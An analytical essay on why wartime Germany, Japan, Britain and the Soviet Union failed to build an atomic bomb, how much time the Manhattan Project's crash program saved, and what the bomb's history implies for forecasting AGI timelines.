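The Germans also used what they had inefficiently. Heisenberg preferred to arrange the uranium in plates. Kurt Diebner, an Army physicist who ran a separate group, began arranging it in a lattice of lumps in the summer of 1942, as Fermi was doing in Chicago. (Ord dates the first German lattice to February 1945, but Reed's survey lists three earlier ones.) In late 1943 Diebner hung 240 uranium cubes in heavy water and got the best German result so far, yet Heisenberg's colleagues in Berlin went back to plates for their next two experiments. They finally used cubes, 664 of them, in a rock cellar at Haigerloch, in southern Germany.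 They estimated that the assembly needed to be about half as large again to sustain a chain reaction.

None of the German reactors had proper control rods, because Heisenberg believed that a reactor would stabilize itself at about 800°C. At Haigerloch the only safeguard was a block of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, that the scientists could throw in if the reaction ran out of control.

A first working reactor would still have been a long way from a bomb. The American heavy-water reactor ran at 300 kilowatts, and at that power it would have needed about 77 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

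### Was Bothe wrong about graphite?

Germany depended on heavy water because it had rejected graphite, and many accounts blame this on a mistake by the physicist Walther Bothe. In January 1941 he and Peter Jensen placed a neutron source in a sphere of the purest graphite that the manufacturer Siemens could supply in quantity. They measured how far neutrons spread before the graphite absorbed them, and used the formula

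σ*a* = 1 / (3*N*²σ*s**L*²).

Here *L* is the distance the neutrons spread, *N* the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, σₛ the cross section for scattering and σₐ the cross section for absorption. The shorter the distance, the more strongly the graphite absorbs neutrons. Bothe found a distance of about 36 centimeters and an absorption cross section of 9.2 thousandths of a barn. Another member of the Uranium Club, Karl-Heinz Höcker, had calculated that neutrons could not multiply in a graphite reactor if this cross section was above 7.8 thousandths of a barn.

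Ord calls this measurement incorrect, perhaps because of impurities, and says the Germans never found the error. In his reactor survey, Reed also called it an error. But in their 2026 paper, Popp and colleagues, including Reed, describe the measurement as "absolutely correct" and heavy water as the right choice for Germany. They cite *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024), which reanalyzed the experiment with modern data.

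That reanalysis supports Bothe's conclusion more than his absorption figure. He used 4 barns for carbon's scattering cross section, as Heisenberg had, but a modern simulation gives 4.93. The low value made his absorption figure about 20 percent too high. The corrected absorption figure for the Siemens graphite is 7.7, barely under Höcker's limit. Fermi's measurements had the same flaw, but he had better graphite, and the corrected figure for the best American kind is 4.1.

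Bothe misunderstood why his graphite absorbed so many neutrons. To find out how much of the absorption came from impurities, he burned some of it and tested the ash. The Siemens graphite contained about seven boron atoms per million, and boron absorbs neutrons strongly, but much of it escapes when graphite burns. Bothe therefore blamed the carbon itself and gave it a cross section of 7.5, more than twice the true value of about 3.2. Two weeks earlier, Fermi had tested ash from American graphite and found less than half the absorption he expected, and Szilard guessed that boron had escaped with the gases.

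Hanle found the boron in the German graphite that April. The Army's reviewers knew about it by February 1942 but thought it practically impossible to produce purer carbon, so Ord is wrong that the Germans never learned what the problem was. Popp and colleagues give Bothe's experiment as the reason the Army chose heavy water, but they also date that choice to May 1940, eight months before the experiment. Bothe may have confirmed a decision that the Army had largely made.

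Park and colleagues conclude that a graphite reactor was infeasible for Germany in 1942, which seems right given the materials it had. The Americans made better graphite largely because they found unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, in Pennsylvania. Germany had imported American petroleum coke until January 1940, and by 1941 its steel industry was short of coke of every kind. But the Americans also had a priority rating high enough to take over a manufacturer's production, and no German official gave the uranium work that kind of priority.

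### Why the German government stopped at research

In December 1941, with the German army stalled outside Moscow, the Army's head of research told the uranium scientists that their work could be justified only if it was certain to have a practical use in the foreseeable future. After a review in February 1942, the Army handed most of the program to a civilian research council. That June, Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not build a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some new buildings, including a bunker for a large reactor.

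Heisenberg's assessment was accurate. Harteck and Groth had spent two years trying to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion and had given up in the autumn of 1941. They switched to a centrifuge design developed by the American Jesse Beams, but shortages and air raids slowed the work. After the war, Beams judged that the Germans were far behind where the Americans had been at the end of 1943.

Popp and colleagues use an estimate of about 10 million marks for the wartime cost of Germany's uranium program, while DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* gives 8 million. At the 1940 exchange rate, 10 million marks was $4 million, so the United States spent roughly 450 times as much. But Germany also spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, which was about as large a burden on its economy as the Manhattan Project was on the American one. Germany could have paid for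 one very large weapons project, and Speer chose the rocket, which was built by forced laborers, about 20,000 of whom died.

### Did the German scientists try to build a bomb?

Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German program, agrees with Popp and colleagues that the Nazi state never began an industrial bomb project. They disagree about whether the scientists tried to build a bomb. Walker writes in his 2024 book, in a passage Popp and colleagues quote, that the answer "depends on the meaning of 'try'". He thinks the scientists did try, if trying means making as much progress as they could with the materials and resources available.

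Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb program. They rely heavily on the German Army's review of February 1942, which drew on 140 secret reports. Its introduction and conclusion praised element 94 (plutonium) as a possible explosive, but the technical chapters described no work on it and did not discuss the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons. Heisenberg's description of an explosive took up half a page of a 42-page report on reactors.

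They also point out that the scientists kept publishing. German journals printed about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by members of the Uranium Club, and Heisenberg edited a book on cosmic rays. In Britain, Peierls followed this literature for the first few years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash program.

Walker has the better case on reactors, since the scientists kept experimenting until American troops were close to Haigerloch, and a shortage of heavy water held them back more than a lack of effort. Popp and colleagues are more convincing on the bomb itself, because a scientist needed no scarce materials to do what Frisch and Peierls had done in a few days. Their claim that Germany had no bomb concept at all may go slightly too far, because the Army had a rough estimate of the critical mass by February 1942. But officials could not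 have worked out what to build from that estimate alone.

Popp and colleagues note in Heisenberg's defense that he was assigned to design a source of power, not a bomb. In Britain, by contrast, Frisch and Peierls had no official task.

Some of the German scientists later said they had not built a bomb for moral reasons. At Farm Hall, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's, said it was because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Reed regards this as self-serving, since the same men had first reacted to the news of Hiroshima with disbelief. This explanation also does not fit the start of the program, when Harteck and Groth offered the War Office a new explosive.

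There are a few signs, though, that some German physicists were reluctant to build a bomb. German scientists needed a cyclotron to make even traces of plutonium, and Germany had no suitable one in working order. It had captured one in Copenhagen and an unfinished one in Paris. Heisenberg helped block a plan to move the Copenhagen cyclotron to Germany, and Wolfgang Gentner, the physicist overseeing the Paris one, kept the Uranium Club from using it. They may have been protecting foreign colleagues as much as obstructing a weapon.

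*New light on Hitler's bomb* (Karlsch and Walker, 2005) presents disputed evidence that German physicists built and tested a nuclear device. Popp and colleagues say the devices Karlsch describes are physically impossible. The Alsos mission found no trace of even the early stages of bomb development.

### Could Germany have built a bomb by 1944?

Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach for Germany, but that a few plutonium bombs by 1944 were conceivable if an aggressive program had begun by about the middle of 1940. They chose 1944 because bombs could have changed the course of the war only if they were ready before the Allied landings in Normandy, or by the end of that year at the latest. They chose 1940 because American physicists published the discovery of element 93 that June. From that paper, a physicist who knew the theory of fission could infer that element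 94, plutonium, would probably be a good bomb material.

They rule out uranium because of the size of the American enrichment plants, which Germany could not have afforded or protected from bombers. Electricity would have been less of a problem than they suggest, because even in its busiest month Oak Ridge used less than 3 percent as much electricity as Germany generated in an average month of 1943.

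The plutonium route was cheaper. The American plutonium works cost about half as much as the V-2 program. German engineers also had experience with shaped charges, which might have helped them with implosion. But they would have needed much more heavy water and uranium, a working cyclotron, and a plant, probably in a cavern, to extract plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel. Even a 100-megawatt reactor would have taken 80 days to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

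The schedule for a German bomb by June 1944 would have been extremely tight. The Americans took two years and seven months from approving full-scale plants to their first test. At that pace, Germany would have had to approve its plants in November 1941. That would have left 17 months for the research between the paper on element 93 and the start of construction, which took the Americans 30 months. The Germans would also have had to avoid any serious delay while building under air attack.

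Popp and colleagues accept that the chance of success was very low. Politics made it even lower, because the program would have had to start just as Germany was defeating France and seemed to have no need for a new weapon. Karl Becker, a trained chemist who headed the Army's weapons development, had killed himself in April 1940. His successor, Emil Leeb, had no scientific background and did not change the program when the plutonium route appeared.

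### How Britain's project joined the American one

Britain had the ideas that Germany lacked. By the summer of 1941 it had the MAUD Committee's plan for a bomb, and its physicists had thought of using plutonium. Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski had fled from Paris to Cambridge with a supply of Norwegian heavy water. In late 1940 they mixed some of it with about a ton of uranium oxide in a spinning aluminum sphere, and reported signs that a larger version could sustain a chain reaction.

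Britain's main difficulty was the cost of a separation plant, which the MAUD Committee had greatly underestimated. Oliphant did not think Britain could afford a bomb even at the low price he expected. A British plant would also have been within range of German bombers.

Roosevelt wrote to Churchill in October 1941 to suggest that the two countries coordinate the work or even run it jointly. British officials were slow to take up the offer. Britain was ahead at the time and they doubted American security, so they set up their own organization under the code name Tube Alloys.

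Within a year the Americans had overtaken the British. In the summer of 1942 John Anderson, the minister responsible for Tube Alloys, advised Churchill that Britain should merge its project with the American one while it still had something to contribute. By then the Americans needed a partner less. In January 1943 they stopped sharing much of their information, and Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation only in August, at a conference in Quebec. James Chadwick then led a group of British scientists to the United States. Frisch and Peierls worked at Los Alamos.

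Halban and Kowarski had moved to Canada to work on heavy-water reactors. The first reactor outside the United States started there on 5 September 1945, a month after Hiroshima.

Merging its project with the American one was a sensible decision for Britain, which wanted a bomb during the war. Britain's early work helped the United States build the bomb sooner, and spending the same years on a British plant could not have done that. But Britain's negotiating position was much weaker in 1943 than in October 1941.

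### Japan's two projects

Japan's army and navy ran separate projects, partly because they disliked each other. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016), the army's project began with an October 1940 report by an officer named Tatsusaburo Suzuki, who concluded that a bomb was possible but that uranium would be hard to find. In April 1941 the army authorized Yoshio Nishina, who had studied under Bohr, to begin research at the Riken institute near Tokyo. The project was called Ni-Go.

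Nishina was an excellent choice. In 1937 he had built the first cyclotron outside the United States, so Japan had equipment that Germany lacked. But his team soon concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but not in practice, and some historians suspect that he used the army's interest to pay for his cyclotrons. His military contact understood the weapon so poorly that, when told a bomb would take 10 kilograms of uranium, he asked why they should not use 10 kilograms of ordinary explosive instead.

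Ni-Go tried to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion. Nishina's target was 300 milligrams a day, according to the diary of one of the project's scientists, reported by the Los Angeles Times (1997). At that rate, he would have needed 91 years to collect 10 kilograms, even if all of it had been pure uranium-235. Allied bombers destroyed the diffusion apparatus in April 1945.

A Japanese navy committee that included Nishina met between July 1942 and March 1943. Its members thought the United States was probably working on a bomb, but that neither the United States nor Germany could finish one during the war. They estimated that Japan would need ten years, and the committee then disbanded.

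Another part of the navy still paid for a small project, F-Go, under Bunsaku Arakatsu at Kyoto Imperial University. Arakatsu also doubted that a bomb could be ready in time. According to the Nuclear Museum's profile of him, the navy replied that it could use the bomb in the next war.

Arakatsu's group was good at nuclear physics but had few people and little equipment. Within ten months of hearing about fission, it had measured 2.6 neutrons per fission, close to the modern value of about 2.4. Shimizu (1982), in *Historical Sketch of the Scientific Field Survey in Hiroshima*, recalls that the military called up two active members of the group and that most of the wider research committee could not carry out its plans. The group completed a basic centrifuge design only a few months before the war ended and never built the machine, because air raids had destroyed most of Japan's industry. When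 Japan surrendered, the group had no evidence that a chain reaction would work.

Japan's most basic shortage was uranium. Japanese missions searched as far away as Mongolia and Burma but found no useful ore. In 1945 Germany sent Japan 1,200 pounds (about 540 kilograms) of uranium oxide by submarine, but the Allies captured the submarine on the way (Physics Today's *Atomic plans return to Japan*). The oxide contained only about 3 kilograms of uranium-235, a twentieth of the weight of enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb, and no separation plant could have recovered all of it.

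The Nuclear Museum finds no hard evidence for the persistent stories that Japan tested a bomb in Korea in the last days of the war. It traces them to a 1946 newspaper article with a single pseudonymous source. After the war, American investigators looked for buildings on the scale of Oak Ridge and found none.

### The Soviet Union during the war

The Soviet Union had an official nuclear program from 1939 but gave it a much lower priority after Germany invaded in 1941. When the work revived in 1943, it employed about 20 scientists and 30 support staff and had only a couple of tons of uranium. Ord finds that Soviet physicists had understood that a bomb needed fast neutrons and correctly judged graphite to be a good moderator. But they had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, so they thought every reactor would need enriched uranium. In 1943 Soviet spies reported that the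 British and Americans were building reactors with natural uranium. The physicists then almost immediately thought of using separate lumps of uranium. They also learned about plutonium from the spies. Their first reactor, copied from a small American test reactor, did not start until December 1946.

### Which causes mattered most?

A lack of ideas explains Germany's failure to build a bomb better than it explains Japan's or Britain's. Without a calculation like Frisch and Peierls's, German officials had no good reason to spend heavily on a bomb. The Americans had not done that calculation either, but they learned of it from the British in 1941, while German scientists had no ally to correct them. Good ideas were not enough for Britain, which lacked the wealth and safety to build the plants.

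Materials were scarce partly because the work had low priority. No American customer had ever ordered as much graphite as Szilard wanted in 1939, and the United States had no large heavy-water industry until the Manhattan Project built one. Germany might have produced more heavy water and uranium if its leaders had insisted. But Japan lacked uranium ore, and more money or a higher priority could not have created deposits there.

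Air raids came too late to explain the main decisions. The Berlin physicists began moving south in the summer of 1943, a year after Speer's meeting with Heisenberg, and the raid on Nishina's laboratory came in the last months of the war. The threat of air raids mattered more, because it made a plant like Oak Ridge a poor investment for any country within reach of enemy aircraft.

The main reason neither Germany nor Japan built a bomb was that officials in both countries judged it would come too late. They were probably right about their own countries. Germany was level with the United States in reactor experiments in mid-1942, but even if it had somehow kept pace from then on, it would have tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after it surrendered. The officials were wrong to assume that the United States could not finish in time either.

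## How long would the bomb have taken without a wartime crash program?

Without a crash program, the first atomic bomb would probably have exploded between 1949 and 1955, roughly four to ten years later than it did. Nobody can test this estimate directly, but the best evidence is how slowly the work went before 1942 and how long other countries took to build bombs after 1945.

The table splits the time from Szilard's idea to the Trinity test into three periods. Like Ord, it dates the start of the full effort to September 1942, when Groves took over and the project got a higher priority.

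| Period | Length | What held the work back | What would have changed the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1933 to December 1938 | 5 years 3 months | Nobody knew of a nucleus that neutrons could split | An earlier chemical test of irradiated uranium would have shortened it |
| December 1938 to September 1942 | 3 years 9 months | Little money, and no convincing plan for a bomb until July 1941 | An earlier calculation would have shortened it; peace would have lengthened it |
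| September 1942 to July 1945 | 2 years 10 months | Building the plants and making implosion work | Fewer mistakes would have saved months; a tight budget would have added years |

A crash program could not have shortened the wait for the discovery of fission, because nobody knew what the plants should make. Testing every element, for which Szilard wanted £2,000, might have revealed fission years earlier. The historian Spencer Weart writes that Szilard was the only person concentrating on chain reactions in those years. Ord notes that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau also had the idea, in 1934, but made little of it. Szilard eventually gave up too, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent, according to a note in his *Reminiscences*. Hahn and Strassmann's paper reached the journal the next day, and five weeks later Szilard sent a telegram to reinstate the patent.

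### Would an earlier discovery have meant an earlier bomb?

If Fermi's group had recognized fission in mid-1934, and the rest of the work had taken as long as it really did, the first bomb would have exploded around the start of 1941.

The early research might well have kept to that schedule. A peacetime government could have afforded to measure cross sections, discover plutonium and perhaps even build a first reactor, since the American program spent only $15 million before the government fully committed to it.

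The difficulty is that a government at peace would have had to pay for the factories. If a government had waited until war broke out in September 1939 and then taken as long as the Americans did from September 1942, it would have had a bomb in July 1942. If the United States had waited until Pearl Harbor, it would have had one in October 1944 at the same pace. A range of 1941 to 1945 seems reasonable, but with low confidence. It is also unclear which country would have been first, since Germany might have entered the war with a bomb program already under way.

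### What did the slow American start cost?

Szilard told a Senate committee working on atomic energy policy in December 1945 that excessive secrecy had delayed the bomb by eighteen months and so prevented its use against Germany (Leviero, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*). His best guess was that the bomb could have been ready "about the spring of 1944". He also said that if the Americans had reached the British conclusions in the fall of 1940, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

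Szilard (1944) had already set out his complaints in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, his notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush. He wrote that officials kept the physicists working on fission apart from the chemist Harold Urey, who was working on isotope separation. In 1939, Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn had made measurements that bore on the fission cross section of uranium-235, but Szilard was so discouraged that he never wrote them up. He was certain that if Urey had known the result, and if they had expected support for separating the isotopes, they would have done the simple calculations that showed a small bomb was possible.

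The notes also list delays that came after the project was funded. The project lost four months to an engineering firm that the scientists considered unsuitable, and five when the executive committee moved the test reactor from Chicago to Tennessee. Realizing how pure plutonium had to be took six months longer than necessary. Some of these delays may have overlapped, so they cannot simply be added together.

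Szilard was not a neutral witness, and his judgment was uneven. In the same notes, he gave the Hanford reactors hardly more than an even chance of running for a reasonable time and wrote that he would not be too surprised if German bombs came first. But his claim about the calculation is believable, because Frisch and Peierls needed only days for theirs.

An earlier calculation would have saved less time than Szilard thought. Bush saw the British draft in July 1941, so an American equivalent in October 1940 would have come nine months sooner. If everything afterwards had gone at the same pace, the Trinity test would have taken place in October 1944. To get a bomb by the spring of 1944, the project would also have had to avoid about six months of later delays, and Roosevelt would have had to approve enormous plants while the country was at peace, before anyone had identified plutonium. A reasonable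 range for the time saved is six to eighteen months, with Szilard's figure at the top. This range deserves moderate confidence because the scenario changes only one or two years of a well-documented program.

### Did the American bomb depend on the British report?

Wellerstein thinks that without the push from Britain, the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by July or August 1945. Szilard went further and wrote that the American government might never have learned that a small bomb was possible.

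Szilard probably exaggerated. By July 1941 the Americans already had Seaborg's results on plutonium and Lawrence's suggestion of a fast-neutron bomb. After Pearl Harbor, officials would have had much more reason to take both seriously. American physicists would very likely have recognized their importance within another year or two.

Wellerstein's narrower claim is convincing because there was so little time to spare. The Trinity test took place only a month before Japan surrendered. With a delay of six months or more, the war might have ended first, and Congress could have asked why the government was spending so much on secret factories. It is fairly certain that the bomb would have been late, but the length of the delay is much less certain. The first bomb would probably have been six months to two years late if the money had continued, and could have been several years late if Congress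 had cut it. That gives a range of 1946 to 1950.

A good report was not enough to get a bomb built. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy with access to secret British files, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. Ord points out that the Soviets learned of its findings at about the same time as American scientists, or slightly earlier. But the Soviet Union was fighting a German invasion, and its bomb project was still tiny two years later.

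### How fast were the countries that came next?

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans compares the nuclear weapons programs that governments have started since 1942 and counts the years from each government's decision to pursue a bomb to its first successful test.

| Country | Decision to pursue a bomb | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
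| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | 1952 | 6 |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | 6 |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 |

None of the four later programs was as fast as the American one, even though their governments knew from the start that a bomb would work. This is the best evidence that the crash program saved years rather than months.

The comparison makes the American project look faster than it was, though, because the start dates leave out earlier research. American physicists had worked on fission for more than three years before September 1942. Counting from the first government support in October 1939, the American bomb took five years and nine months, about as long as the British and French ones. The other countries' start dates also leave out earlier work. The Soviet Union had revived its project in 1943, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Hymans himself warns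 that all such lists are unreliable, partly because governments keep their nuclear history secret.

Some American scientists expected other countries to catch up quickly. In December 1945 a conference in Denver, whose participants included Arthur Compton, concluded that other nations could develop a bomb in three to five years no matter how well the United States kept its secrets. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years and eight months later.

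### What did proof, publication and spying save?

The later programs had three kinds of help that the Americans lacked. The most basic was proof that a bomb was possible. Ord compares governments before Hiroshima to bidders in an auction where even the losers pay. A government could spend a fortune and get nothing if the bomb turned out to need more than it could afford. Hiroshima removed much of that risk, and the Soviet Union expanded its program immediately. But proof mainly helps a government decide to start, and Hymans counts from that decision, so it probably shortened the times in the table only a little.

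Smyth's official account, released on 12 August 1945, was more useful for planning. It covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. Groves expected some information to leak as scientists left the project, and wanted a clear line between what they could and could not discuss. Any reader could learn which methods had worked, so a later program had less need to try every method.

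The first release also contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, which had shut down the first Hanford reactor. The government removed the sentence from the second release. Ord recounts that Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the deletion and realized the problem must be important.

The Soviet Union needed Smyth's account less than other countries did because its spies had already supplied much of the same information. By one Soviet estimate, they delivered about 10,000 typewritten pages. The German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had come to Los Alamos with the British, passed on a very detailed description of the implosion bomb in October 1945. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one or two years. If so, without it they would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, five or six years after their decision, which is close to the British and French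 times. The estimate is an informed judgment that nobody can check. The Soviets also had other advantages. The head of their program thought that uranium captured in Germany brought forward their first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year.

These cases suggest that a capable country in peacetime needed about six years to build a bomb after deciding to, even with proof that a bomb could work and Smyth's account to draw on. A country going first, without either, might have needed six to eight years.

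### Why did many later programs take longer?

Bombs took longer to build as technical knowledge spread, which suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) finds that all seven programs launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since then, only three had succeeded by 2012, and those took about 17 years on average.

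Hymans mainly blames political leaders who bullied their scientists. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the engineer Mahdi Obeidi how long he would need to get Iraq's first centrifuge running. Obeidi thought it would take two years, but he was afraid to say so and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, the rotor cracked on its first test run. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

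Groves also set harsh deadlines, and Szilard complained that authority went to people who "know only what they are told about our problems". But American scientists had more freedom than Obeidi. In September 1942 the Chicago laboratory received an order to stop developing any cooling system that could not help produce useful amounts of plutonium by spring 1944. Szilard wrote that if the scientists had obeyed, DuPont would not have had the water-cooled design it used at Hanford.

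China's program shows that a poor country could build a bomb if its experts had enough freedom. China tested its bomb three years ahead of its original target. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans credits the program's success to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran it and valued expertise above political loyalty. Hymans also finds that the countries that failed had a higher average income per person than those that succeeded.

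Management is probably not the whole explanation, because the kind of country that tried also changed. MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, gives Italy and Sweden as examples of countries that developed centrifuges but did not build weapons. If well-run, wealthy countries mostly chose not to build bombs after 1970, the later average is weak evidence of how fast they could have built them. The programs before 1970 are a better guide to how long the United States or Britain would have taken without a crash program.

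### Could a slower program have found a cheaper route?

The Manhattan Project may have missed the best way to enrich uranium because it was in a hurry. In 1941 the American program gave Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, nearly four times as much money for centrifuges as it gave the researchers working on gaseous diffusion. Beams could not get his machines to work well enough. The project's leaders left them out of the production plans, then dropped the approach altogether in 1944. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009) describes the technology as still immature when the Americans abandoned it.

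In the early 1950s Gernot Zippe and Max Steenbeck, who were prisoners in the Soviet Union, solved the mechanical problems with a small team. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, summarizes Kemp's account of their three main changes:

- The rotor spun on the tip of a needle, like a toy top, with almost no friction.
- Loose bearings let it settle around its own center of mass, so it did not vibrate.
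- Electromagnetic fields turned it, as in an electric motor.

Engineers already knew how to do all of this before the Manhattan Project began. Ord estimates that the resulting centrifuges are about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

Kemp concludes that a workable centrifuge was possible during the war and that Beams's group never developed its preliminary design far enough. Wellerstein adds that the project tried many methods but usually gave each one to a single laboratory, so when Beams went in the wrong direction, there was nobody else to try a different design. In February 1944, Szilard thought secrecy had slowed the work at Westinghouse, the company developing the machines, and was "far from" satisfied that centrifuges were a poor method.

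Kemp is probably right that the centrifuge was possible, but that doesn't mean anyone was likely to build it by 1945. British, German and Soviet teams also worked on centrifuges during the war, and none of them produced a practical one. Zippe and Steenbeck succeeded only several years after the war. Kemp told MIT News that the technology remained a barrier for many countries until the 1970s and 1980s.

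A slower program would therefore probably not have gotten its first bomb from centrifuges before the 1950s. It could have saved money sooner by making only plutonium. Later, centrifuges would have made uranium bombs affordable for many more countries. Kemp (2014) judges in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge design without foreign help.

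### What if there had been no war?

A peacetime American government would have had little reason to spend heavily on the bomb. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* records that on 18 December 1941, eleven days after Pearl Harbor, Conant told the program's scientists that only the military value of atomic bombs justified an all-out effort.

Reactor research would probably have continued anyway, because physicists wanted to study chain reactions and the Navy wanted a new way to power ships. A government with a working reactor would soon have known that it was making plutonium. If such a government had decided between 1944 and 1952 to build a bomb, and had then needed six to eight years, the first test would have come between 1950 and 1960.

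Confidence in this range is low because a world without the war could have differed in many other ways. If Hitler had never come to power, many of the refugees who worked on the American and British programs might have stayed in Germany or Hungary. If the great powers had armed against each other without fighting, one of them could have started a crash program in peacetime out of fear.

The timing is easier to judge if we assume that the war happened but the United States kept to modest research. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all did this, and none of them had a working reactor when the war ended. The Americans were richer and safer, so they might have decided between 1943 and 1947 to build a bomb. If the work then took six to eight years, they would have had one between 1949 and 1955.

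### How much credit does the crash program deserve?

The ranges in this table are judgments based on the evidence above, and a reader could reasonably move most of them by a year or two.

| Change to history | First bomb | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists recognize fission in 1934 | 1941 to 1945 | Low |
| The United States commits in 1940 | January 1944 to January 1945 | Moderate |
| No British report | 1946 to 1950 | Moderate that it would be late, low on how late |
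| War, but no crash program | 1949 to 1955 | Moderate |
| No war | 1950 to 1960 | Low |

The discovery of fission made a bomb possible. Once physicists understood fission, any rich and determined country could probably have built a bomb within about six to eight years. This claim is fairly firm, because every program launched before 1970 succeeded, including those of countries much poorer than the United States. Its main weakness is that all of these programs except the American one began after Hiroshima.

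The crash program explains why there was a bomb in 1945. The evidence for this is strong, since four other powers knew the same basic physics and none came close by then. How many years the program saved is much less certain, because the estimate of four to ten years depends on when a government without a crash program would have decided to build a bomb. The postwar programs give better evidence about how long the work took than about when that decision would have come.

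## What does the bomb's timeline say about when AGI will arrive?

People who forecast AGI use the bomb's history to argue that experts can dismiss a technology shortly before it arrives, that a technology can leap far ahead of its earlier trend, and that scientists can reach an enormous goal within a few years. The bomb supports some of these arguments much better than others. Its history is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AGI is far away, but almost no help in estimating when it will arrive.

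### Do experts dismiss a technology just before it arrives?

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that Rutherford called atomic power moonshine and that Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction within a day. He concludes that nobody should rely on experts' assurances that AGI is impossible or very distant, because a single idea can overturn them.

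The story is less dramatic than it sounds, because Szilard's idea was useless until fission was discovered five years later. But Russell is right that Rutherford had shown only that the methods of 1933 would not work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, makes a more careful version of the argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He points out that in 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and Wright helped achieve it two years later. In 1939, Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before his own reactor ran.

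Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "decades" when a technology really was decades away. He argues that experts feel much the same whether it is decades away or close, because in both cases they do not yet see how to build it. They also judge the difficulty by their current tools, which improve. He estimates that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field of neural networks could do about five years earlier.

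He adds that the timing depends on the people who know the most, so everyone outside the leading project will be even more surprised. Heisenberg, for example, did not believe the first report of Hiroshima.

Fermi is a weaker example than Yudkowsky suggests. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a fuller account. Fermi's first response to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, and then put it at 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote if they might die of it.

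One question on the website is what physical argument Fermi could have had for his skepticism. In early 1939 he had a reasonable one, because nobody had yet measured how many neutrons a fission releases. He changed his mind as evidence came in. Later in 1939 he was confident that a graphite pile would work, and in May 1941 he gave it even odds. This does not fit the website's claim that he remained a skeptic almost until his reactor started.

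### The denials that nobody retells

Famous mistakes show that experts can be wrong, but not how often, because correct predictions get less attention. People remember the predictions of Rutherford, Wright and Fermi because events proved them wrong. Few people cite what Heisenberg told Speer in June 1942, that Germany could not build a bomb, because he was right.

To learn what a denial is worth, a forecaster needs to know how often experts deny a technology that is near and how often they deny one that is far away. As an illustration, suppose AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years. Suppose experts would call it distant 95 percent of the time if it were distant, and 80 percent of the time even if it were near. After hearing them call it distant, the chance that it is near is

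(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 17 percent.

The denial hardly changes the estimate. If experts made the same mistake in only 20 percent of cases where AGI was near, the answer would be 5 percent. Yudkowsky in effect claims that the first case is the realistic one. His anecdotes make that believable, but they cannot establish it without a count of the denials that turned out to be correct.

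Even forecasters who knew the exact odds would sometimes look badly wrong. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected number of further rolls is always 20, so someone who understood the die completely would still predict 20 more rolls just before the last one. Similarly, if a technology has a small, steady chance of arriving each year, a forecaster who says it is far off just before it arrives shows only that they did not know which year it would be.

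The American program's leaders mostly erred in the other direction, expecting the bomb too early. The bomb most surprised people who had no workable design in mind or did not know about the project.

When someone denies that a technology is near, the denial is more informative if they can explain it. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them, and the other named a score of 80 or 90 percent on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. Within months, somebody reached about 70 percent on that test.

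Surveys of experts have a similar problem. Yudkowsky cites one in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Those asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50 percent chance within 44 years, while those asked about every *occupation* gave a 50 percent chance within 121 years. A commenter on the essay suggests a partial explanation: the second group had first estimated dates for several individual occupations and may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later still. Either way, a gap of 77 years between two nearly equivalent questions suggests that the respondents had no firm basis for a date.

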